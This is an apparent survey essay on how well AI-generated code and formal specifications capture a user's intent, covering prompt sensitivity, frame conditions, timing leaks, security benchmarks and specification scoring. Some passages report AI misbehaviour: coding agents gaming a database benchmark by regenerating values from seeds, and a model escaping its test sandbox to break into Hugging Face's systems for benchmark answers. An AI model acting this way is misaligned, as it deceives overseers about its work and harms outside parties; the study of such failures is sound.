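Small changes to a prompt's wording alter the generated code. *Code Roulette* (2025) found this for typos, synonyms and paraphrases, but it compared the programs by their grammatical structure. Like CodeBLEU, that measure can count programs as different even if they behave alike. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) replaced words with synonyms to find how much a prompt could change before the model's code failed. Smaller changes caused failures on complex tasks, and on advanced topics such as data structures. However, all four models tested were old, and they included Codex and Llama 2.

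In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, some of them more recent, on prompts with vaguer words, typos or a deleted constraint. Of these changes, only the typos clearly preserve the meaning. On the short HumanEval prompts, about 40 programs went from failing to passing for every 100 that went from passing to failing. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, the gains and losses were almost equal, so the average score barely moved even though many individual programs switched between right and wrong. Competition problems also repeat much of their information in examples and input rules, so a damaged sentence does less harm.

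In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program has to find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. With the original prompt, a model subtracted the length of the longest single road instead of the longest route, and got 14 rather than 11. When Akli and colleagues deleted the upper limit on road lengths from the prompt, the model solved the problem. They suggest that the limit, next to a warning about large numbers, had steered the model towards the wrong formula. That is a plausible guess from reading the two programs, but it is hard to confirm.

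Rewording the requirements for larger programs has a modest effect on average. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 three versions of the requirements for 38 applications. The mean score for working features was 0.418 with the original text, 0.497 with a clarified version and 0.492 with a paraphrase. Since the paraphrase helped almost as much as the clarification, the extra clarity probably explains little of the gain.

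### Whether a precise prompt is already a program

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that writing more precise instructions in ordinary language was the wrong way to close gaps like these. In "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'", an essay from the late 1970s, he argued that formal notation is a help rather than a burden, because its few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He pointed to mathematics, which made little progress as long as mathematicians wrote their arguments in words.

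Programmers often go further and conclude that a user who wants to leave the model no choices might as well write the code. The model has to choose any output the prompt leaves open, so the user would have to specify the output for every input. A text that does this is already a program, written in a language badly suited to the job.

For some tasks, a complete prompt needs about as much detail as the code. A prompt for calculating postage has to include every weight band and price, and the code contains little else. Even for `remove_duplicates`, the two assertions that express S_keep are longer than the line of code they check.

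But the argument has two flaws. Users don't need to specify a single output for each input, because they often accept several, as the teacher may when two students tie. And a prompt can determine which outputs are right without including a way to compute them. "Find the prime factors of this number" has only one right answer, apart from the order of the factors, but the prompt contains no hint of how to find them quickly.

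Data compression is a striking case. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, an implementation of a widely used compression format in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. Its central requirement is that decompressing what was compressed returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every x

The project has a proof of this property. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and a change could go in only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds and other libraries were faster than both. The agents could change the algorithm freely without anyone having to rewrite the requirement.

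A defender of the argument can reply that the line is short because it omits most of what users want. Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy it without compressing anything. Adding "and the result is always shorter" would make the requirement impossible to meet, since there are fewer short files than long ones and two different files cannot share a compressed form. The lean-zip project uses benchmarks to measure speed and efficiency separately from the proof. One line is enough to rule out lost data, but a user who wants other people's software to open the files must also specify the format, which takes far more than a line.

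## Security and other requirements the prompt leaves out

Anyone who asks for a database wants it to store data, but few people would say so in the prompt. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, used coding agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents repeatedly revised each store to make it faster on a standard benchmark. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became roughly six times faster and still passed its correctness tests. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests.

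The benchmark used a fixed formula to compute each value from its key and a small seed. The new code kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read, so it could not return data that the formula had not generated, such as a user's photograph. The study's example specification has 250 million keys with 100-byte values, or 25 GB of data, and a memory budget of 8 GB. The seeds need only 4 GB, so everything fits in memory and the store can avoid the slower disk.

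In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later analysis by much the same group, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) blame both the predictable test values and the requirements, which never stated that the store must keep whatever users supply. They admit that this hadn't occurred to them. The requirements may deserve less blame, because the example specification does require a read to return the last value written. A store that keeps only 16-byte seeds cannot do this for every 100-byte value, since there are 2^800 such values and only 2^128 seeds. The tests checked the requirement only for values that a formula could reproduce. Liu and colleagues propose, among other remedies, testing with random values that the store cannot predict.

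Other requirements were missing from the prompt. When a specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, the first working store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. The specification's author had assumed that any reasonable store would leave some memory free. After the researchers added a field for free memory, the same agent wrote a store that left about 15% free. Krentsel and colleagues describe a hypothetical request to "put and get values", which omits the requirement that a value survive a crash.

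A shortcut can be a flaw for one user and a good optimisation for another. One store used each key directly as a position in a table, which worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. With text or widely spaced numbers as keys, two entries could land in the same position, and the store would silently return wrong data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user whose keys will always be closely packed should say so in the specification, which makes the shortcut legitimate.

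### Side effects and frame conditions

A checker can test whether code removes duplicates from a list by examining its output. Checking that the code does nothing else is harder, because it might alter its input, delete a file, send the list to a stranger or keep a copy in a log, and nobody can list every such effect in advance. Even a complete specification of the output doesn't rule out other effects. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Requiring its output to be (x + y) mod 256 determines the answer for all 65,536 pairs of inputs but doesn't limit the circuit's timing or power consumption.

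This version of `remove_duplicates` has a side effect:

```python
def remove_duplicates(x):
    x.sort()
    return [n for i, n in enumerate(x) if i == 0 or n != x[i - 1]]
```

It sorts the list and then keeps each number that differs from the one before it. For [3,1,3] it returns [1,3], as S_keep allows. But `x.sort()` also rearranges the caller's own list. Suppose a user keeps the respondents' answers in a second list, in the same order:

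| | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| before the call | [3,1,3] | ["yes","no","no"] |
| after the call | [1,3,3] | ["yes","no","no"] |

Respondent 1 answered "no", but after the function call the answer in the data is "yes". The function's output is correct, so a test that checks only the output will pass.

A frame condition prevents this by listing what the program may change and requiring everything else to stay the same. Let s(l) be the content of a memory location l before the run, s′(l) its content afterwards, and F the set of locations the program may change. The condition is

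s′(l) = s(l) for every existing location l outside F.

Here F should be empty, and the function violates the condition because the first entry of x changes from 3 to 1. In Dafny, the programmer lists the objects a method may change in a `modifies` clause, and the verifier rejects the method if it could change any other existing object. The programmer therefore doesn't have to list everything that must stay the same. The condition's name comes from the "frame problem", which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

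The list protects only what the model of the machine includes. If the model covers objects in memory but not files or the network, a program can meet the condition and still email the survey to someone. A wider model can make the condition too strict, because an empty F would forbid even a temporary file that no user would mind.

An agent can also cause side effects while it is working, before there is finished code to check. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model, while taking a cybersecurity benchmark, exploited an unknown flaw in its test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. The task rewarded correct solutions but had no stated requirement that the model work them out inside the test environment.

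### Secrets and requirements that compare runs

A program can also reveal a secret without changing anything. The function below checks a four-digit PIN and stops at the first wrong digit:

```python
def check(secret, guess):
    for i in range(4):
        if guess[i] != secret[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

It returns True for the right PIN and False for any other, and it alters no existing data. Suppose each comparison takes a millisecond and the PIN is 7291:

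| Guess | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | False | 1 ms |
| 7000 | False | 2 ms |
| 7200 | False | 3 ms |
| 7290 | False | 4 ms |
| 7291 | True | 4 ms |

An attacker can try 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until a reply takes longer, which reveals the first digit, and then repeat this for each remaining digit. This takes at most 40 guesses, compared with up to 10,000 without timing the replies.

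But no single run of the leaky function is wrong. Four other checkers could use delays so that the first answers every wrong guess after exactly 1 ms, the second after 2 ms, the third after 3 ms and the fourth after 4 ms, while all four answer a correct guess after 4 ms. These checkers are safe because their timing reveals nothing beyond the answer. Every run of the leaky function has the same input, answer and time as a run of one of them. A specification that is checked on each run separately therefore cannot accept all four safe checkers and reject the leaky one.

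Secrecy requirements are a problem for any specification that is a set S of input–output pairs, even if the output includes the running time. They are also a problem for the definition of a match, because it has the user accept or reject each pair separately. To cover secrecy, the definition has to let the user accept or reject the program's set of runs as a whole.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is a requirement of this kind. Split the input into a secret part h and a public part l, and let o(h, l) be everything an attacker can observe, which here means the answer and the time. Noninterference requires that

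o(h₁, l) = o(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l.

In other words, changing only the secret must not change anything the attacker can observe. The PIN function fails, because the guess 7000 takes 2 ms if the PIN is 7291 and 1 ms if it is 1234. But no working PIN checker can meet the condition in full, since the answer has to depend on the PIN. The usual solution is to permit that one disclosure by comparing only secrets for which the guess gets the same answer. The function above still fails this weaker test, but one that always compares all four digits passes:

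```python
def check(secret, guess):
    wrong = 0
    for i in range(4):
        wrong += guess[i] != secret[i]
    return wrong == 0
```

(Timing on real processors is less regular, so programmers normally use a library function designed for the purpose, such as Python's `hmac.compare_digest`.)

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on T, the whole set of a program's runs. An ordinary property is a set P of permitted runs, and the program has it if every run in T is also in P. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted *sets* of runs, and the program has it if T itself is a member of H.

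Not all hyperproperties concern secrets. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of a phone whose energy-saving mode should never use more power than its normal mode for the same actions. Showing a violation takes two runs, one in each mode. Some speed requirements are also hyperproperties. For example, a requirement that 95% of replies arrive within a set time is one, because a single slow reply doesn't violate it.

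Wayne's article is about TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs. TLA+ can't express such requirements directly. One workaround is self-composition, which joins two copies of a program into one larger program. For the PIN checker, both copies would get the same guess but different PINs, and an ordinary postcondition would require them to take the same time whenever they give the same answer.

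Requiring new code to return the same outputs as the old code does not ensure that it protects secrets. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that write a faster version of a function, together with a machine-checked proof that it is equivalent to the original. This is a good defence against tricks like the one in the database example, because a database that loses photographs is not equivalent to one that keeps them. But the two PIN checkers return the same answer for every input, so an agent could replace the safe one with the leaky one, prove them equivalent and correctly report that the code is faster.

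### Benchmarks that score function and security separately

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combined 28 applications, including a forum and a store for credit card numbers, with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Functional tests first checked whether each program handled requests correctly. The programs then faced attacks written by security experts, such as attempts to read files outside the permitted folder or run commands hidden in a request. Other checks searched the program's database for poorly protected passwords. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, but the program may still be unsafe if every attack fails.

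One of the applications is a calculator that receives an expression such as "2+3" and returns the result. In Python, the simplest solution is a single call:

```python
eval(expression)
```

This returns 5, as the user wants. But `eval` runs any Python expression it receives, so a visitor could send one that deletes files from the server.

For the 11 models in the study, the attacks succeeded against roughly half of the programs that had passed the functional tests. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for 60% of tasks, the most of any model. Its o3-mini did best at writing programs that were both working and secure, at 35% of tasks.

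Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used larger existing projects. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks based on security fixes in open-source Python software. For each task, the researchers took the version before the fix, removed the flawed feature, and used a model to write a request for that feature that included no security guidance. An agent had to rebuild the feature, and separate sets of tests checked its function and its security. The researchers kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both.

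SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. Its code worked for 57.0% of tasks but was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. That share is probably lower in everyday programming, because every task in SusVibes is one where a human programmer had already introduced a flaw. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

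One of the insecure solutions had a timing leak much like the PIN checker's. The task was to write the function that verifies passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately, which made the reply measurably faster than for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames were real.

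Asking for security helped less than one might hope. The SusVibes agents already had a general reminder to consider it, and Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger instructions with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first picks the likely types of flaw | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
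| Prompt names the relevant type of flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the type of flaw produced about six more secure solutions out of 186, a gain so small that much of it could be due to chance. Both instructions also reduced the number of working solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have focused on security and neglected ordinary requirements and unusual inputs.

The BaxBench results were more encouraging. Vero and colleagues found that a general reminder considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models they tested with it, but not those of the other models. Listing every expected flaw gave the best combined scores but generally reduced the number of programs that worked. For a few applications, including the forum, reminders turned mostly insecure programs into almost entirely secure ones. The models could evidently write secure code for these applications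 but didn't until the prompt asked for it.

### Whether security rules depend on the application

A security checker might not need the prompt if everybody wants code without exploitable flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public catalogue of common flaws, and SusVibes covers 79 of its categories. Nobody wants a search box that lets visitors run commands on the server, whatever the website is for. Memory safety, which rules out reading or writing outside the memory a program may use, is similarly general, and engineers can prove it for a library without knowing who will use the library. General rules like these are valuable because they protect users who didn't think to ask for them.

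But information leaks when it reaches someone who shouldn't have it, and who should have it depends on the application. Code that shows every user's email address may be right for a staff directory and a serious breach in a clinic's booking system. Running a visitor's code is a flaw in the calculator but the main purpose of a website for practising Python, although the site should isolate that code from the rest of the server. Noninterference has the same form for every program, but somebody has to decide which inputs are secret, what an attacker can observe and which disclosures to permit.

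The design of Vero and colleagues' benchmark supports this second view. They had experts work out attacks from each application's specification instead of relying on static analysers, tools that look for flaws without running the code. This was partly because static analysers raise false alarms and miss real flaws.

The SusVibes agents also had trouble identifying which general types of flaw were relevant. When they had to choose from the catalogue, they picked an average of 7.2 types per task, although only about 1.1 applied. They still missed a third of the relevant types in the tasks they went on to solve securely, and over 40% in the others.

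Breaking a general rule is strong evidence that code doesn't match the prompt, even if the prompt never mentions security. Following every general rule is much weaker evidence that the code is safe. For example, a program that lists everyone who answered a survey twice can follow them all, but whether it may publish that list on the web depends on what the user promised the respondents.

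## When a formal specification captures the prompt

A verifier needs a specification, so somebody first has to translate the prompt into one, a step called formalisation. The resulting specification S can be too loose, allowing a pair outside the user's set I, or too strict, forbidding a pair inside it.

Suppose the user with the survey wants every number that occurs once in the input to occur once in the output, in any order. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the candidates compare as follows:

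| | [1,3,4] | [4,3,1] | [1,1,3,4] | [1,2,3,4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user accepts | yes | yes | no | no |
| S_drop allows | yes | yes | yes | no |
| S_drop, without repeats and in the original order, allows | yes | no | no | no |
| S_keep allows | no | no | no | yes |

S_drop is too loose, and the fixed-order version is too strict. S_keep is both, because it allows an output the user would reject and forbids the outputs the user wants.

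### What a pass or a fail implies

Assume for now that S and I cover the same inputs. If S is a subset of I, every program that satisfies S matches the prompt, since each input-output pair it produces is in S and therefore in I.

If S is too loose, this guarantee disappears. S then allows some output b for an input a that the user would reject. Take any program that satisfies S and make it return b whenever the input is a. For S_drop, the result could be:

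```python
def remove_duplicates(x):
    if x == [1,2,3,2,4]:
        return [1,1,3,4]
    return [n for n in x if x.count(n) == 1]
```

This program still satisfies S_drop on every input, but it doesn't match the prompt. A pass therefore implies a match only if S lies within I.

The argument for a fail runs the other way. A program that violates S produces at least one pair outside S. If I lies within S, that pair is also outside I, so the program doesn't match. But if S is too strict, it forbids some output b that the user would accept for an input a. Take a program that matches the prompt and make it return b for a. It still matches, yet it violates S. A fail therefore implies a mismatch only if I lies within S. (A fail here means that the program violates S, not that the verifier gave up looking for a proof.)

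Loose specifications thus cause false passes, and strict ones cause false fails. Only S = I rules out both. Avoiding just one kind of error is trivial, since a specification can allow every output to prevent false fails or forbid every output to prevent false passes.

A very loose specification can still help find bugs. "The output contains only numbers from the input" barely constrains how a program handles duplicates, but a program that violates it is wrong whether the user wants [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4]. Someone who relies on a pass as evidence that the program is correct needs a much stricter specification.

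Preconditions can make S too loose or too strict. If S covers fewer inputs than the user expects, it is too loose, because the program may do anything on the rest. If S covers more, it is too strict, because it restricts what the program may do on inputs the user never meant to supply. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, describe a task that asks for the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not itself prime. A language model wrote a postcondition that required the result to divide n and to have no divisor from 2 up to its own square root. Because the specification had no precondition, a verifier reported a bug in the correct program for n = 1, which is outside the task. The postcondition is also too loose, since for n = 15 it accepts 1 and 3 as well as the right answer, 5.

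### Two opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Researchers usually call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Dai and colleagues swap the terms, as do Lee and Heo (2026) in *Expecto*.

| | Not too strict (I lies within S) | Not too loose (S lies within I) |
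|---|---|---|
| Lahiri; Richter and Wehrheim | sound | complete |
| Dai and colleagues; Lee and Heo | complete | sound |

Both usages are reasonable. It makes sense to call a specification sound if every bug it flags is real when the specification is used to find bugs, or if it allows only what the user wants when it is used to describe the user's intent.

The task `can_arrange`, which asks for the last position where a list drops, illustrates the clash in terms. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Flash formalise it 30 times, and five of the specifications were correct. The most common wrong version, which appeared eight times, accepted the right answer but also accepted -1 for lists that contain a drop. Dai and colleagues call this version complete but unsound, while in Lahiri's terms it is sound but incomplete. It is too loose, so the faulty `can_arrange` that overlooks a drop at the start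 of the list satisfies it.

### A loose specification that experts labelled strong

People overlook looseness too. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, re-examined Dafny specifications from an earlier dataset whose creators had reviewed each one by hand. For the task of finding the elements that two lists share, GPT-4 had written a specification equivalent to this one:

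```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in y ==> (n in a[..] && n in b[..])
ensures forall k, m :: 0 <= k < m < |y| ==> y[k] != y[m]
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `y` is the result, `a[..]` is the contents of the list `a`, and `==>` means "if ... then". The first line means that any number in the result is in both lists. The second means that no number occurs twice in the result. The reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", their highest grade.

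The lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] share 4 and 5. The specification correctly accepts [4,5] and [5,4], but it also accepts [4], [5] and the empty list. An empty list has no elements that could violate either line, so a program that always returns `[]` satisfies the specification for every pair of lists.

The mistake is that the first line works in only one direction. It keeps unshared numbers out of the result but doesn't require the shared ones to be in it. Changing the first `==>` to `<==>`, which means "exactly if", repairs this:

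```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in y <==> (n in a[..] && n in b[..])
```

With this change, only [4,5] and [5,4] remain.

The repaired specification still captures only one reading of the prompt. Suppose the lists are [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], and each entry is an item in a shop's stock. A user who wants to pair off identical items expects [2,2], but the specification requires [2], so it would accept code that is wrong for this user and reject code that is correct.

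### Scoring a specification without code

Nobody needs a program to find the fault in the shared-elements specification. A few input–output pairs are enough, and Lahiri uses them to compute a score:

1. Take a test with a known right answer, such as the two lists above with the output [4,5].
2. Put that output in the place of the program's result and check whether the specification accepts it. If it doesn't, either the specification is too strict or the test is wrong.
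3. Alter the output, for example by dropping a number or inserting a random one. The altered outputs are called mutants, and Lahiri makes up to five per test.
4. Check whether the specification rejects each mutant.
5. Divide the number of rejected mutants by the total.

The original specification passed the second step but scored only 0.6, because it accepted mutants such as [4] and [5]. A specification that allows every output would also pass the second step but score 0.

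For Python assertions, these checks only require running the assertion. A Dafny specification may refer to all integers, which no computer can try one by one, so the verifier has to reason about each pair instead. This can fail even on simple facts. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to consider every possible divisor up to 96, and it may not do so without help. A mutant might therefore appear to be rejected only because the verifier could not complete the proof. Lahiri argues that a failure on the mutant is still good evidence of a real rejection, because the verifier has already succeeded with the right output, which poses almost the same problem.

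The method worked on 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. But at least two more "strong" specifications were too loose. One, for the largest difference between two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million as the answer for [1,2,3]. The second step also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

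Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had earlier used whole programs as mutants in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). They had a language model write many solutions to each task, kept the ones that failed a test, and counted how many of these each postcondition rejected. This takes more work than altering outputs, but the errors are closer to those that models make. A random change to a number may produce an output that no plausible program would return, so rejecting it is weak evidence that a postcondition catches realistic errors.

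### What a perfect score can miss

The score depends on which inputs the tests contain. In the dataset's three tests for shared elements, no list contains a repeated number. On such lists, the reading that requires [2] and the reading that requires [2,2] accept the same outputs, so their specifications get the same score whatever the mutants. A test needs repeated numbers to distinguish them.

The expected outputs may also reflect the wrong reading. GPT-4 formalised "remove duplicates" in this dataset as keeping one copy of each number, and Lahiri's check caught the error because the expected outputs left out every number that appeared more than once. If GPT-4 had also written the tests, they would probably have contained the same misreading, and the specification would have scored well.

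A score below 1 doesn't always mean the specification is wrong. If the prompt allows either order and a mutation turns [4,5] into [5,4], a specification that correctly accepts the result still loses a point. Because mutation changes only the output, the score also doesn't measure whether the specification forbids a program to rearrange the user's list or leak a secret.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, look for looseness without tests. Their tool starts with a program that satisfies the specification, alters the program, and uses the verifier to check whether the altered version satisfies the specification too. If it does, the tool searches for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The altered program and that input together prove that the specification allows more than one output for the same input.

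One task in the VeriEquivBench benchmark is to count the rungs that must be added to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The postcondition only requires that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even though a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1 needs 462 more. VeriEquivBench labels this specification strong. Silva and colleagues proved that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark's single-function files allow more than one output. A language model assigned those labels, but human labels in another dataset had similar errors. Silva and colleagues changed 20 of the human labels, 19 of them from strong to weak.

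Their tool can also prove the opposite, that a specification allows exactly one output per input. Neither result shows whether S is too loose for a particular user. The repaired specification for shared elements allows two orders, and both may be fine. S_keep with a fixed order allows one output per input, which is wrong for the user with the survey. The tool does provide a concrete pair of outputs, such as 462 and 0, to compare with the prompt.

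### How well models write specifications

Early results suggested that models could write useful but incomplete specifications. Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write a postcondition that accepted all correct outputs for up to 96% of HumanEval tasks. On average, these postconditions rejected up to 81% of the faulty programs.

They also tried Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, and the postconditions caught 64 of them, about one in eight. One bug was in a function that reverses the direction of a line. The function kept only about ten digits of the direction, which caused errors far from the origin. Given a one-line comment and the code, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that the new direction must equal the negative of the old one. The assertion is too loose to be a full specification because it doesn't check the line's position, but the faulty code still violated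 it.

Later studies report success rates from 28% to 99%, mostly on variants of the same short HumanEval tasks. Differences between models explain part of this range, and differences in how the studies define success explain at least as much.

Richter and Wehrheim asked GPT-5 (Chat) to write Python contracts, each made up of preconditions and postconditions, and 81.1% of these raised no false alarm on the correct program within 60 seconds. When the model wrote only postconditions, the figure was 13.0%, mainly because the verifier tried inputs outside the task. The researchers then tested the contracts against a median of 55 faulty programs per task. Of the contracts that had raised no false alarm, 39.5% rejected every faulty program. This is a demanding standard, since a contract that caught 54 of 55 counted as a failure. One sentence in the paper treats the 39.5% as a share of all contracts,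 but the paper's definition supports the narrower reading. Dai and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that formalisation remains hard.

The researchers also supplied inputs known to trigger each bug. When the verifier had to find such inputs itself, the share fell to 29.9%.

Lee and Heo used a less strict standard, under which a specification had to accept all the right outputs but only had to reject more than half of the wrong ones. They made the wrong outputs by shuffling the right ones among the inputs. Their system, Expecto, met this standard for 103 of 164 HumanEval tasks (63%) and 59 of 127 harder competition problems. In 42 of the 61 HumanEval failures, the specification accepted the right outputs but also too many wrong ones. Expecto's results stayed fairly stable when Lee and Heo raised the rejection threshold, so the low threshold probably isn't the main reason for its success.

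Expecto can also correct errors while it writes a specification. It formalises the outline of a task first, then fills in the parts one at a time, checking the unfinished specification against three known right answers as it goes. Expecto succeeded on 103 tasks, while a version that wrote the whole specification in one step succeeded on 75.

Correction made a larger difference in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, VeriSpecGen, splits the prompt into single requirements and writes tests for each one. Some tests contain outputs that the specification must accept, and others contain outputs or inputs that it must reject. For "find the most frequent element", one requirement is a rule for ties. If the specification accepts 2 for the list [1,2] when the rule requires 1, the test for that rule fails, and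 the model rewrites only the clause for that rule. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to write new ones that the specification fails.

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen reached 86.6% on the VERINA benchmark, compared with 59.0% when the model wrote the specification directly. With tests but without the split into requirements, the score was 73.8%, barely above the 72.2% the model achieved by criticising its own work. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, tests without the split lowered the score from 29.3% to 20.9%, while the full system raised it to 50.3%.

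VeriSpecGen takes the expected outputs for its tests from a program that a language model wrote. If that program and the specification reflect the same misreading of the prompt, the internal tests won't reveal it. The 86.6% score doesn't have this weakness because it comes from VERINA's own hidden tests, but a user with an ambiguous prompt and no hidden tests would be exposed to it.

### When the benchmark is the problem

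In benchmarks that require a proof, a good specification can fail because nobody finds the proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models write specifications for HumanEval in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. For each task, a model had to prove that the specification accepts every correct output in a test set, which held about 756 on average. The specification failed if the model could prove that it also accepts any of ten wrong outputs. The best result was 28%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

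But the researchers also tried the first step on specifications that human experts had written and cross-checked. Only 30% of these passed, even with the best model writing the proofs. The 28% is therefore close to the most the procedure could have detected, and it mainly measures how hard the proofs are.

*CLEVER* (2025) compares specifications with each other instead of with tests. For each of 161 HumanEval tasks, the model writes a specification in Lean and then has to prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. In principle, this covers every input, including those that no test contains. However, the method assumes that the reference interprets the prompt correctly, and *VERINA* (2025) objects that relying on a reference doesn't reflect real use, where none exists.

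In the original evaluation, the best system succeeded on 3 of the 161 tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the evaluation with Claude Code running Opus 4.6. It proved equivalence for 67 tasks (41.6%) over several attempts, but produced an arguably valid specification for 159 (98.8%).

Most of the gap came from the references. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. A common mistake was to write "and" where the specification needed "if ... then". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" would become "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty.

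In another 13 tasks, the reference was sound but Claude had formalised a different, defensible reading of the prompt. Many of the differences concerned edge cases. Asking Claude to write out every reasonable reading helped little. For the 105 tasks it hadn't solved in the previous run, it produced 290 specifications, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

An equivalence proof can succeed even when no program can satisfy either specification. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so two unsatisfiable specifications are equivalent however different they are. Two of Claude's proofs succeeded in this way.

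The 98.8% also calls for some caution because it rests on the agent's own judgement of its specifications, which Sosso and colleagues inspected for errors. The CLEVER team reviewed only the findings about the benchmark. The audit found no fault in the reference for 80 tasks, and Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of these, or 81%. This figure is firmer, but it is a lower limit on Claude's success because some of the other 15 specifications captured a different reasonable reading of the prompt.

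None of these studies tested models from the second half of 2026, which may well do better. The earlier results leave little doubt that a strong model with tools and several attempts can formalise most short, well-described functions. It is harder to tell which of its specifications are wrong when there is no reference or hidden test to compare them with.

### State, interfaces and concurrency

HumanEval functions take an input and return an output. Most real code also reads and changes data that persists between calls, and specifications for such code are much weaker so far. Lee and Heo ran Expecto on 501 Java methods from Defects4J. For 42 of them, the specification accepted the behaviour in all the passing tests and caught the bug. For 401, it accepted that behaviour but was too weak to catch the bug. They also reran the method of Endres and colleagues, which succeeded on 6 or 14 of the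 501, depending on the prompt. Many of its assertions were wrong because the code depended on the state of objects or had side effects, and others didn't compile.

A class invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every operation on an object, is one way to handle persistent data. For example, if a list stores its length, that length must equal the number of items. Lahiri argues that one good invariant can replace hundreds of postconditions and is easier for people to review. He also cites VeriStruct, a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for data structures such as linked lists and hash maps.

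Libraries raise a similar problem, because users care about how the functions in an interface work together. *P³* (2026) extends mutation scoring to whole libraries. It alters a library's code, runs the altered code to record how it behaves, and counts how often the interface's specifications reject the changed behaviour. A language model also reviews the specifications for ones that add little or no constraint.

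When several calls run at the same time, even a simple postcondition can stop making sense. Suppose an account holds £100 and two people each withdraw £10. The obvious postcondition for a withdrawal is

new balance = old balance − amount.

If the calls overlap and the program works, the balance is £100 when the first call starts and can be £80 by the time it ends. The postcondition requires £90, so it rejects a correct program. If the program is faulty, both calls may read £100 and both may write back £90. The balance then reflects only one withdrawal, but the postcondition accepts it. A better specification would cover both calls and require a result that they could have produced by running one after the other.

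Even experts can miss such a requirement in a system they have verified. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The program carried out each request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but the specification didn't require this. Other researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification.

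## Whether any procedure can certify intent

Somebody could have caught the omission in IronFleet by comparing its specification with a fuller account of what the users wanted. But a person would have had to write that account, and could have left out the same requirement. The difficulty is general, and it leads to an argument that no automatic check can establish that code matches a prompt:

1. Code matches a prompt if it does what the user would accept.
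2. A machine can check code only against something explicit, such as a specification, a set of tests or another program.
3. Any explicit object that stands in for the user's intent may misstate it.
4. Finding out whether it does takes either the intent itself, which only the user has, or another explicit object, which may misstate it too.

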